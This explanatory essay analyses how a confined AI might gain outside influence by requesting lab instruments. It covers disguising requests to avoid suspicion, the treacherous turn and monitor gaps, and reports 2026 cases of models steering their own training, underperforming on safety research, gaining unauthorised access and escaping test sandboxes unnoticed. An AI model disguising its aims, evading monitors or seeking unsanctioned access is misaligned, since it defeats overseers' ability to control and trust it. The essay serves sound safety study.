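# Requests by a Confined AI for Access to Instruments, and Whether They Could Lead to Influence over the World

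## The boxed AI and the request for instruments

A boxed AI is an AI system that its operators have cut off from the outside world, except for a limited channel for exchanging messages with it. The idea comes from research on how people might safely use machines smarter than themselves. If such a machine turns out to have aims its makers did not intend, isolation should contain the damage. But the AI can still send messages, and people may act on them. It could ask its operators to connect it to sensors, machines or networks. They might agree for good reasons of their own, and the connection could then give the AI influence that nobody intended.

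Suppose a pharmaceutical company keeps a research AI on computers with no network connection. Staff load published papers and the company's own test results, type in questions and read the answers on a screen. They ask which of several hundred compounds is most likely to slow a kidney disease, and after some weeks the AI has cut the list to forty. It reports that the existing data cannot distinguish between these forty, but that a routine test on cultured cells would provide the missing measurements. It says it could finish the study in two weeks if the company connected it to the laboratory's robot, which pipettes liquids into plastic plates, incubates them and reads the results. Technicians working from its written instructions would need four months, because each round of tests depends on the one before.

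This request is ordinary. A human chemist in the same position would ask for the same thing, and what the AI has told the company may well be true.

The box is everything that isolates the system, such as the lack of a network cable, the locked room and the rule about who may bring in a memory stick. A channel is any path by which information passes between the AI and people or machines outside, whether or not anyone planned it. Here the planned channels are the keyboard, the screen and the files that staff load. A gatekeeper is a person who can release the AI or widen its access. A company probably has several, such as a head of research, a security officer and perhaps an engineer who happens to have the right password.

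An instrument is any external device or service to which operators could connect the AI. A sensor gives the AI information, and an effector lets it change something outside its box. Few devices are purely one or the other. The robot's plate reader is a sensor and its pipetting arm is an effector, and the study needs both because the AI has to choose an experiment and then see the result. A telescope is close to a pure sensor, but an AI that decides where it points is also moving several tonnes of steel. Even looking up a web page means sending a request to someone else's computer.

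A grant is a decision by the operators to connect the AI to an instrument without releasing it. The difference between a grant and ordinary advice is smaller than it looks. Technicians who carry out the AI's written instructions put the same liquids in the same plates as the robot would, but they read each step first and can refuse to do it. A grant removes this human check, which is why it saves much of the time it does.

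An oracle AI is a system designed only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to control one in a 2012 paper. Boxing restricts an oracle less than it restricts other systems, because answering a question does not obviously require any other contact with the world. The drug study does not fit this picture well, because no paper yet contains the answer and somebody has to run an experiment to get it. If an oracle replies that it cannot tell without more data, its answer is honest, but it is also close to a request for a sensor.

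### Three ways confinement can end

A boxed AI might break out by exploiting a flaw in the hardware or software that holds it. It might also persuade, bribe or frighten a gatekeeper into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI box experiments, games in which one person played the AI and another the gatekeeper, were about this kind of release. The remaining possibility is that the AI stays in the box and its operators give it instruments.

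Operators can guard against escape by looking for flaws, removing unnecessary hardware and sometimes proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. They can guard against release by adopting a rule that nobody lets the AI out, and everyone will notice when somebody proposes to break it. Neither defence is much use when operators grant the AI access to an instrument, because the AI has exploited no flaw and the rule against release is still in force. After the robot is connected, the head of research can still tell the board in good faith that the system is confined.

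Access to an instrument is also the least an AI could ask for. If it asked to be released, it would be asking for everything at once, and it would have to explain why a question about kidney disease requires that. Instead it asks for one device, the robot, for one purpose and for two weeks, after which the company can disconnect it. The operators already want the results the robot would produce, since they set up the AI to get results of this kind. They can budget for the three and a half months of technicians' time that refusing would require, but nobody knows how to estimate the risk of agreeing.

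Habit also makes the request easier to approve. Laboratories connect software to equipment all the time, so they already have a form for such requests, and the person who signs it may never have thought of the job as gatekeeping.

### From Turing to Vinge

In the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine sensors and effectors. He imagined replacing the parts of a whole man with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled by an electronic brain. Turing noted that the machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and that this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. The remark reads as half a joke. He seems to have had in mind a huge machine blundering about, and he didn't suggest that it would have ulterior aims.

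Turing thought the method would probably work but was far too slow and impractical. He proposed starting with a brain that had more or less no body and at most the organs of sight, speech and hearing. It would work on subjects such as games, translation, cryptography and mathematics, most of which need little contact with the world. This is close to a boxed AI with a few sensors and no effectors except its voice, although Turing chose it for practicality rather than safety. The passage already contains the difficulty in the drug study, because the wheels that would let the machine learn for itself would also make it dangerous.

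I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, extended the idea to machines beyond human ability. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Safety would then depend on the machine's own answers, and Good did not discuss how people would know whether to believe them.

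Good assumed that the machine would have equipment. He thought its artificial neural network had to be well integrated with its input and output, its "sensorium and motorium", so that it could learn from experience as a child does. He would also have given it a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar installation for retrieving information, because these "would add little to the total cost". The drug company could likewise reason that using a robot is cheap once it has paid for the AI. Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this a serious obstacle, because such a machine could instead upgrade itself bit by bit, "by acquiring new equipment", until nobody would recognize it as the same machine. Good offered this as a solution, but a reader worried about confinement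 would see a machine acquiring new equipment as the problem.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that confinement could work. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be available and would threaten the human status quo, but thought people could surround these machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and held that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

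Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, within years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set the prisoner free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and an eight-hour working day gives the prisoner about 900 years.

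Speed probably helps the prisoner less than these figures suggest. The prisoner can spend centuries composing a message, but the jailers still need an afternoon to read it, argue about it and reply, so the prisoner gets few chances to learn how they react. Vinge also did not describe the advice. He relied on the reader's sense that a clever captive with that much time would think of something, which is plausible but not demonstrated. He regarded the fast thinker as the weak case, a human-level mind running faster. He found it hard to say what a superior kind of mind would be like, and we can learn little about one from the thought experiment.

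The phrase "helpful advice" is the part relevant to instruments. Vinge's prisoner gives its masters advice they are glad to hear, and acting on it sets the prisoner free as a side effect. (*Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine text, lacks the phrase. Its prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which could also describe an escape that involves no advice.) The research AI's suggestion about the robot has the form of such advice, since it is useful in itself and the people who receive it have every reason to follow it.

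Vinge argued separately that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would leave it clearly less able than an unfettered version, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. The same pressure applies to confinement, because a company whose AI waits four months for technicians is competing with companies whose AIs already have the robot.

### The four premises

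The argument about instruments concerns a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its operators intended. It has four premises, though neither Good nor Vinge set it out step by step.

1. *Motive.* A misaligned AI in a box would gain from having instruments, and so has a reason to ask for them.
2. *Disguise.* Its request would look like the request an honest AI would make in the same position.
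3. *Consent.* Someone with the power to make the grant would make it.
4. *Conversion.* The AI could use the instrument to gain influence over the outside world that the operators did not intend.

Therefore a misaligned AI could gain unintended influence over the world while it remains in its box.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. Motive assumes that access to instruments is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps achieve other aims. It fails if the AI has no aims beyond the question in front of it, or if it can achieve any such aims inside the box. Disguise fails if dishonest requests contain signs of their real purpose. For example, the AI might ask for the robot when the existing data is enough to rank the forty compounds, or ask for access to the robot's network port as well as its arm. A misaligned AI planning what writers on AI risk call a "treacherous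 turn", behaving well while it is weak and acting on its real aims once it is strong enough, would take care to avoid such signs. Consent fails if the company has decided in advance to refuse all such requests and sticks to the decision. Conversion fails if the robot sits in a sealed room with a short list of harmless liquids and a person inspects every plate before it leaves.

If any one of the four premises fails, the AI cannot gain influence by this route. A company that cannot tell an honest request from a dishonest one may still be safe because its robot can do so little. As an invented example, if each premise had an even chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold one time in sixteen. The premises are not independent, though, because an AI shrewd enough to disguise its request well is probably also shrewd enough to find a use for the robot.

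The more an instrument could do, the less likely anyone is to grant it. A pipetting robot on a closed bench is easy to approve but hard to turn to any other purpose, while an unrestricted network connection is easy to repurpose but hard to get approved. The argument that a confined AI could gain influence through such requests works only if some request is modest enough for a sensible person to approve and powerful enough to matter, or if a run of modest grants adds up to a large one. Whether such requests exist depends on the particular instruments and the people in charge of them, so reasoning about the AI's motives will not settle the question.

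The conclusion is also limited to the existence of a route. It does not establish how often an AI would take that route, and it does not imply that every request for instruments is hostile. The AI in the drug study may want the robot for exactly the reason it gave, in which case a company that refuses loses three and a half months without preventing any harm.

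## Why a confined AI would want instruments

The premise that a confined AI would want instruments rests on the fact that an agent that picks the best action open to it cannot do worse when it is given more options, because it can ignore the new ones and do what it would have done without them. An AI that can use the pipetting robot as well as answer questions still has every option it had before.

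This holds only if unused options have no downside for the AI. Even an idle robot might have one, for instance if the company watched a connected system more closely than a sealed one. "At least as high" also allows for a tie, and an instrument has no value to the AI if its best action never involves using that instrument.

### What access is worth and what asking costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI can achieve 10 units of whatever its aims favour through its answers alone. Using the robot would achieve 14 units if the robot suits its purpose, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. The AI has to commit to one or the other. Using the robot is then worth 14p on average, and access to it is worth max(10, 14p) − 10. At p = 0.5, using the robot is worth only 7, so the AI would stick to its answers and access is worth 0. At p = 0.9, using the robot is worth 12.6, so access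 is worth 2.6. Access has value only when p is above 10/14, or about 0.71.

Information can make access more valuable. If the AI could use a sensor to find out in advance whether the robot would suit its purpose, it could use the robot when it did and rely on answers when it did not. It would gain 4 with probability p and lose nothing otherwise, so the robot and sensor together are worth 4p. At p = 0.5 they are worth 2, although the robot alone is worth nothing. In the standard model of decisions, free information never has negative value, and it has zero value only if it could not change any decision.

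Even if access would be valuable, the AI must decide whether to ask for it, because asking could arouse suspicion. If a request succeeds with probability 0.3 and access is worth 2.6, the expected gain from asking is 0.78. The AI should therefore ask only if the expected loss from arousing suspicion is below 0.78. Suppose any request carries a 10% risk that the company shuts the AI down, which would lose it the 10 it could have had from answering questions. The expected loss is 1, so the AI does better not to ask. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, and it does better to ask.

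So an AI can want access without asking for it, and a company cannot conclude that its AI has no use for instruments just because it has never received a request. The calculation also does not depend on the AI being misaligned. An AI that wanted only to find the best kidney drug would have different numbers from the 10 and the 14, but it would compare them in the same way.

### Instrumental goals

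The example assumes that the AI has aims an instrument could serve. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any aims would be enough. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Omohundro counted any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or architecture. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so by its own standard it should resist being switched off. It should also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost every goal, and its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts. If operators prevent a system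 from changing its own code, and the change would serve its goals, Omohundro expected the system to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Confinement is a barrier of this kind, and requesting an instrument is one way around it.

Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things because those things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out tax returns without any urge to, because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals. He also argued that an AI with a modest goal might still make large demands. For example, an AI that has finished ranking forty compounds could keep using the robot to check the ranking, and then to check those checks,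 as long as further tests had no downside for it.

Some researchers on confinement have assumed that the thesis is right. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) starts from the drives in considering what a contained AI might want, including access to more resources. The paper adds that if the thesis is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. Assuming the thesis is sensible when designing a box, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

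Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post, rejects Omohundro's inference, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only inside the search space that its programmers defined. A chess program searches through sequences of legal moves, and no legal move stops anyone from pulling the plug. The objection seems right about chess programs but is less convincing for the research AI, which produces text and so has requests for the robot in its search space as well as rankings. The robot is useless to the AI if it evaluates text only by how well a ranking fits the data on file, but Omohundro's argument applies if it considers what will happen after people read the text.

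### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a version of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal arguments that they could prove. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

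They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they took the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, subtracted the reward for s itself (over which the agent has no control), and averaged the result over many possible reward functions R:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [best achievable value from s − R(s)]

The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that must stay in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. This again shows the value of extra options, here averaged over goals instead of calculated for one goal.

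The main theorems concern how many reward functions make a powerful position worth seeking. Imagine a boxed AI that can decline a robot and end in state A, or accept it and end in either B or C, whichever it prefers. Its reward depends only on the end state, and its reward function gives the three states the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order. A receives the 2 in two of the six possible orders, so accepting the robot is optimal in the other four. If accepting let the AI choose among nine end states instead of two, it would be optimal for nine-tenths of the orders.

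The general proof takes any reward function under which declining is strictly better and swaps the values of A and B, which makes accepting strictly better. Every reward function that favours declining therefore has a partner that favours accepting, so those that favour declining can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for any environment in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Such models usually treat being switched off as a single end state, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its average reward does best to avoid it. In their example, the video game Pac-Man keeps its rules but an arbitrary reward function replaces its scoring. It is then usually best not to die at once, although most such functions look nothing like the real score.

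The theorems assume an optimal agent that sees the whole state of its world, so they may not fully apply to a real boxed AI, which sees very little of its own. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise anyway. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to policies that come within a small margin of the best possible value.

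"Most" in the theorems means a majority when every rearrangement of a reward function counts equally, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good one, and adds that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. The drug company wants a reward function from the minority that does not encourage it, and the theorems do not establish how likely the company is to find one.

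A deeper criticism is that training may not produce a maximiser of any reward function. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common. The result could be an agent that plans how to get reward, or a set of habits that happened to earn it in the past. A system of habits might ask for the robot because chemists in its training data ask for robots, or it might never ask. The theorems do not cover such a system. They give reason to suspect that a capable planner with unknown aims would want instruments, but they do not show that a particular trained AI is such a planner.

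### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The theorems treat an instrument as a way to reach more outcomes. In the drug study, the AI needs the robot in order to learn something, and this motive depends on how much a mind can learn by thinking alone.

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence would solve problems such as ageing and disease. He objected that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published. Somebody has to run experiments, and many of these have to wait for cells or patients to respond.

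In a 2012 paper, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a brain in a vat could not become superintelligent, because intelligence grows out of rich, continuous exchange with an environment through senses and a body. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. Such a network would already have the connections that a boxed AI lacks.

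Yudkowsky took the opposite view in the short story *That Alien Message*. People in a world much like ours, but with an average IQ of 140, notice stars flickering one per second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The flickers form a grid of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. A second grid follows ten years later. By the third, physicists have most of a theory of the universe the grids came from, which has different dimensions from their own. They eventually conclude that they live in a simulation and that its makers are rather stupid. Half a billion years pass inside the simulation in three days outside, so its people are roughly 60 billion times faster than their keepers.

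Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. A single bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but halving them four million times could eliminate nearly all of them. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

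A computational physicist disputed this claim in a 2023 essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The first frames of a video carry a lot of information, but the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty. The frames also lack the evidence that matters. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes on them with roughly ten billion times as much force. On video they fall side by side without approaching each other, which would look like evidence against gravity between masses to a viewer who had never heard of the Earth. To measure that force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with very heavy balls and shield it from draughts. The physicist accepted that an AI with the same experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not that it could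 have found them without those experiments. The essay's own images of an apple and blades of grass are computer graphics, made by software that does not include general relativity, so a viewer could not deduce the theory from them.

One commenter replied that a superintelligence might find general relativity simpler than Newton's theory, and so might think of it first. This may be true, but it only addresses how the AI would come to consider the hypothesis, which is what Yudkowsky wrote about. The physicist asked what would justify choosing it over its rivals, and that requires observations that distinguish between them. Yudkowsky's own account of the limits allows for this, since data uncorrelated with a quantity carry no information about it, just as four million bits about the stars would not help the drug company.

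Biology is probably harder to guess than physics. A few short equations cover a great deal of physics, but how a kidney cell responds to a compound depends on details produced by evolution that are unlikely to follow from any equation. An AI should get furthest by thinking alone in mathematics, games and codebreaking, the subjects Turing proposed for a machine without a body. In the drug study, thinking alone might let it shorten the list of forty compounds but not reduce it to one.

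If Kelly and Heylighen are right, a boxed AI is weaker than Vinge's prisoner. It cannot plan in detail around a world it has hardly observed, and it may be wrong about its keepers. But the same limits give an honest AI better reasons to ask for instruments and the company better reasons to agree, because the AI cannot do the work without experiments. Fast thinking would make the robot even more attractive, because at the speed of Vinge's prisoner, the robot's two weeks would last about 38,000 years for the AI, and the technicians' four months more than 300,000.

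If Yudkowsky is right, the AI needs less data, so a request for more should be less convincing. It would still want instruments, because even a mind that can infer most of physics from a few pictures needs some way to act on the world. The people in his story spend half an hour of their keepers' time learning the keepers' psychology and persuading them to grant internet access. They then read the keepers' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the keepers had. After that, they rely on outside laboratories to make things for them.

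### Designs that remove the motive

If an AI wants instruments because they serve its aims, designers could try to build one whose aims no outside instrument would serve. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes such a design for a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose actions that bring it reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner, if capable enough, would do best by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward, and power over the world would help with that. The proposed design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is meant to remove the incentive to seek such power.

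1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. While the door is closed, no information can leave.
2. The AI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives each output a reward between 0 and 1.
3. This continues for a fixed number of steps, called an episode. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the AI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
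4. The AI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

The AI's rewards for the episode are fixed by the time its words can affect anything outside, so power in the outside world comes too late to increase them. In the earlier example, using an instrument beyond the door earns a reward of 0, while giving answers earns 10. Access to the instrument is therefore worth max(10, 0) − 10 = 0.

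The AI also has to believe that events outside the room can't affect its reward, and this is the hard part of the proof. BoMAI learns a model of its world from experience, and two models might fit that experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is the number finally stored in the computer's memory, which somebody outside might later alter. An AI that believed the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the alteration. Cohen and colleagues therefore made BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that includes events outside the room as well as inside should need more memory than one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens.

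The safety result rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that gives the AI a reason to meddle outside takes more memory than the true model. If the assumption holds and the penalty on memory is strong enough, BoMAI will probably, from some point on, plan only with harmless models. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. This is encouraging, but far from enough to establish the assumption. The proof also covers only what happens eventually, and they offered informal arguments for the period before that. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it has to consider an enormous number of models of the whole world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a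 later version of the work, reaches the same conclusions with the same reservations.

BoMAI would still value instruments inside the room, since they could raise its reward before the door opens. The drug company could not connect BoMAI to a robot elsewhere in the building without breaking the seal. The company could instead ask BoMAI to propose a test, open the door, run the test and start a new episode with the results. But the operator would have to reward each proposal before anyone knew whether it was good, so BoMAI would gain by making its proposals convincing, whether or not they were good.

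The counterfactual oracle is meant to address the problem that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make predictions that come true because people believe them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts a rise in stock prices. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty with oracles. It also repeats the point Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2012 that isolating a misaligned oracle does not guarantee much. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the worst-case assumption that at least one of the messages the oracle could send would cause people to release it. They then looked for a reward that would make this message worthless to the oracle.

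In one design, an oracle writes down its answer, such as a company's profit next quarter, before a random event determines whether anyone will read it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then read the answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system then waits until the real profit is known, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is I × S, where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its true expectation. The oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader, because its reward is already 0 whenever there is a reader. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

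Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. An oracle scored on predictions that people read could settle on 10.5, because announcing 10.5 makes the profit 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones, so operators get an unmanipulated forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, which differs slightly from what happens when they do.

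Such an oracle would gain nothing by asking for the robot, but the company would still have to run experiments. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The company would have to run the study without having seen the AI's advice, and let the automatic system read the results. It must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

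The design assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion, points out that this may only shift the problem to building a scorer that is secure against a superintelligence. The scorer is also a sensor, because it needs data on what happened in the world. One participant suggested making the scorer too simple to attack by having it only measure the distance between the oracle's answer and the recorded outcome.

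Another objection in the discussion is that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might understand that nearly identical copies of it will face similar questions after it shuts down. If it cares how well they do, it has a reason to want release. Both designs depend on an AI that cares only about one episode, and the drug study conflicts with this because each round of tests should prepare for the next. The company could lengthen the episode to cover the whole study and count the robot's results towards the reward, but the AI would then have a reason to want the robot.

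## What a request reveals about the AI that makes it

An honest research AI and a misaligned one can ask for access to the laboratory robot in the same words and give the same true reason. The company can confirm that reason and still not know what else the AI would do with the robot.

The premise of disguise does not require the two AIs to behave identically. It requires only that a request should barely change what the company believes about its AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

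P(misaligned | request) = P(request | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(request)

The bar means "given", and P(request) is the overall chance of seeing such a request, whichever kind of AI makes it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies are in the drug company's position and the AI is misaligned at 100 of them. Each company should then start from a 10% probability that its AI is misaligned. Honest AIs ask for the robot 60% of the time, because the study needs it. Misaligned AIs ask 75% of the time, because they have the same study to finish and may have other uses for a robot. That makes 540 requests from honest AIs and 75 from misaligned ones, or 615 in total. For a company that receives the request, the probability that its AI is misaligned is therefore 75/615, or about 12%.

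Suppose the AI asks instead for access to the company's email system, which nobody needs for testing compounds. If 2% of honest AIs and 20% of misaligned ones would do this, 18 requests come from honest AIs and 20 from misaligned ones, and the probability that the AI is misaligned rises to 20/38, or about 53%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.25 for the robot and 10 for the email system. It also depends on the starting probability, so a company that began at 1% would reach only about 9% after the email request.

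A strategic AI would therefore make ordinary requests. If misaligned AIs asked for the robot exactly as often as honest ones, the probability would stay at 10%. But to maintain this disguise, the AI has to give up every instrument that an honest chemist would not need and limit how often it asks. Ten requests with a ratio of 1.25 each would raise the probability from 10% to just over 50% if they were independent evidence. Requests within one study are not independent, because one experiment tends to create the need for another, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a company that keeps a record of every request should learn more than one that judges each request alone.

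No company knows the real rates. To estimate them, someone would need a collection of AIs already known to be misaligned, which would leave out the best-disguised ones.

### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to expect an AI to disguise its aims. He was answering the proposal that developers confine a new AI and release it only if it behaves well. His reply, an argument known as the treacherous turn, has five premises.

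1. The AI has aims that its operators would oppose if they knew about them.
2. It understands that the operators are watching, and that they may shut it down or alter it if they dislike what they see.
3. While it is weak, acting openly on its aims would fail.
4. Behaving well brings it things that serve those aims, such as continued operation, trust and wider access.
5. Later it becomes strong enough that human opposition no longer matters, and good behaviour stops being useful to it.

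*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the fifth premise in terms of two capability thresholds. Past the first, an agent can take what it wants by force instead of trading for it, and past the second, it can resist being shut down or having its goals changed. An AI might reach the second threshold well before the first, and being granted access to an instrument could help it reach the second.

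If the first four premises hold, an honest AI and a misaligned one would both behave well in the box, so good behaviour hardly helps the company tell them apart. The test is no more informative with a more capable AI, because it does its work better and makes fewer alarming mistakes whatever it intends to do later.

Bostrom also described turns that involve no waiting. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It could even deliberately malfunction in a way that misled the engineers who examined it into trusting the next system more. In another example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by being useful, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The research AI might likewise ask for the robot only to finish the study, then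 think of a second use for it a week after the company connects it. Examining the request could not have revealed a hidden purpose, because the AI had none when it asked.

In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) complained that people often discuss arguments of this kind as if they showed that disaster is likely, when they show only that it is possible. Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build general AI, also thought the dangers came from AIs that maximise a reward, not from AI as such. His first complaint seems fair when applied to the treacherous turn. If a treacherous AI would behave as well as a safe one, a company that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance its AI is treacherous should stay near 10% after seeing good behaviour. But the argument gives the company no reason to start at 10% instead of 1% or 50%.

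### Whether a deceiver would slip

An AI has to learn to deceive before it can do so. *Treacherous Turn* also covers a 2016 reply by Goertzel, known as the "sordid stumble". He argued that faking human values is harder than having them, so an AI without them would give itself away before it learned to fake them.

A clean record is better evidence against misalignment when deception is hard to keep up, because a deceptive AI would then slip more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the initial probability of misalignment is 10%, and that an honest AI does something alarming by mistake in 1% of months. If a misaligned AI that is hiding its aims does so in 2% of months, a year without incident lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 9%. If it slips in 10% of months, the same clean year lowers the probability to just over 3%. A longer clean record would lower it further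 in both cases.

Confinement makes the pretence easier, however, because the research AI answers questions about compounds all day and seldom meets a situation in which its values would show. Goertzel's objection is stronger for an AI that raises children or runs a town. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who pretend, so they may learn early how to say the right thing.

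Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* makes a different argument, based on the order in which a model learns things. Deception needs several precursors, including long-term goals and situational awareness, meaning that the model understands what it is and that people are training it. Wheaton thought these two were very unlikely to appear during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Whether deception emerges in later training depends on which precursor comes first, and Wheaton considered the dangerous orders unlikely. For example, a model that learns to want what its trainers want before it understands its situation has no conflicting goals to hide. Models in 2026 clearly have considerable situational awareness. That removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't settle what order they learned things in or whether they have long-term goals.

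Another objection is that clumsy deceivers should appear before skilled ones, and that developers would catch them and be on their guard. This has partly happened. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects cases of what it calls "sparks of scheming". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. N8 Programs did not find the malicious schemer of the classic argument behind such cases. GLM-5.3, for instance, was concerned that dishonest shortcuts would corrupt its training. But an AI that conceals something for a good reason has still shown that it can conceal things.

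People noticed all of these cases, which supports the objection, but they do not always notice promptly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In August the company found that those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

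Automatic monitors also have gaps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that monitors work best against elaborate plans and may miss a well-disguised request for a robot, which takes only one unremarkable sentence.

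### Looking inside the AI

Two AIs that send the same request may have arrived at it differently, so developers could try to find out how the AI reached its decision. They could examine its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and the numerical activity inside the network.

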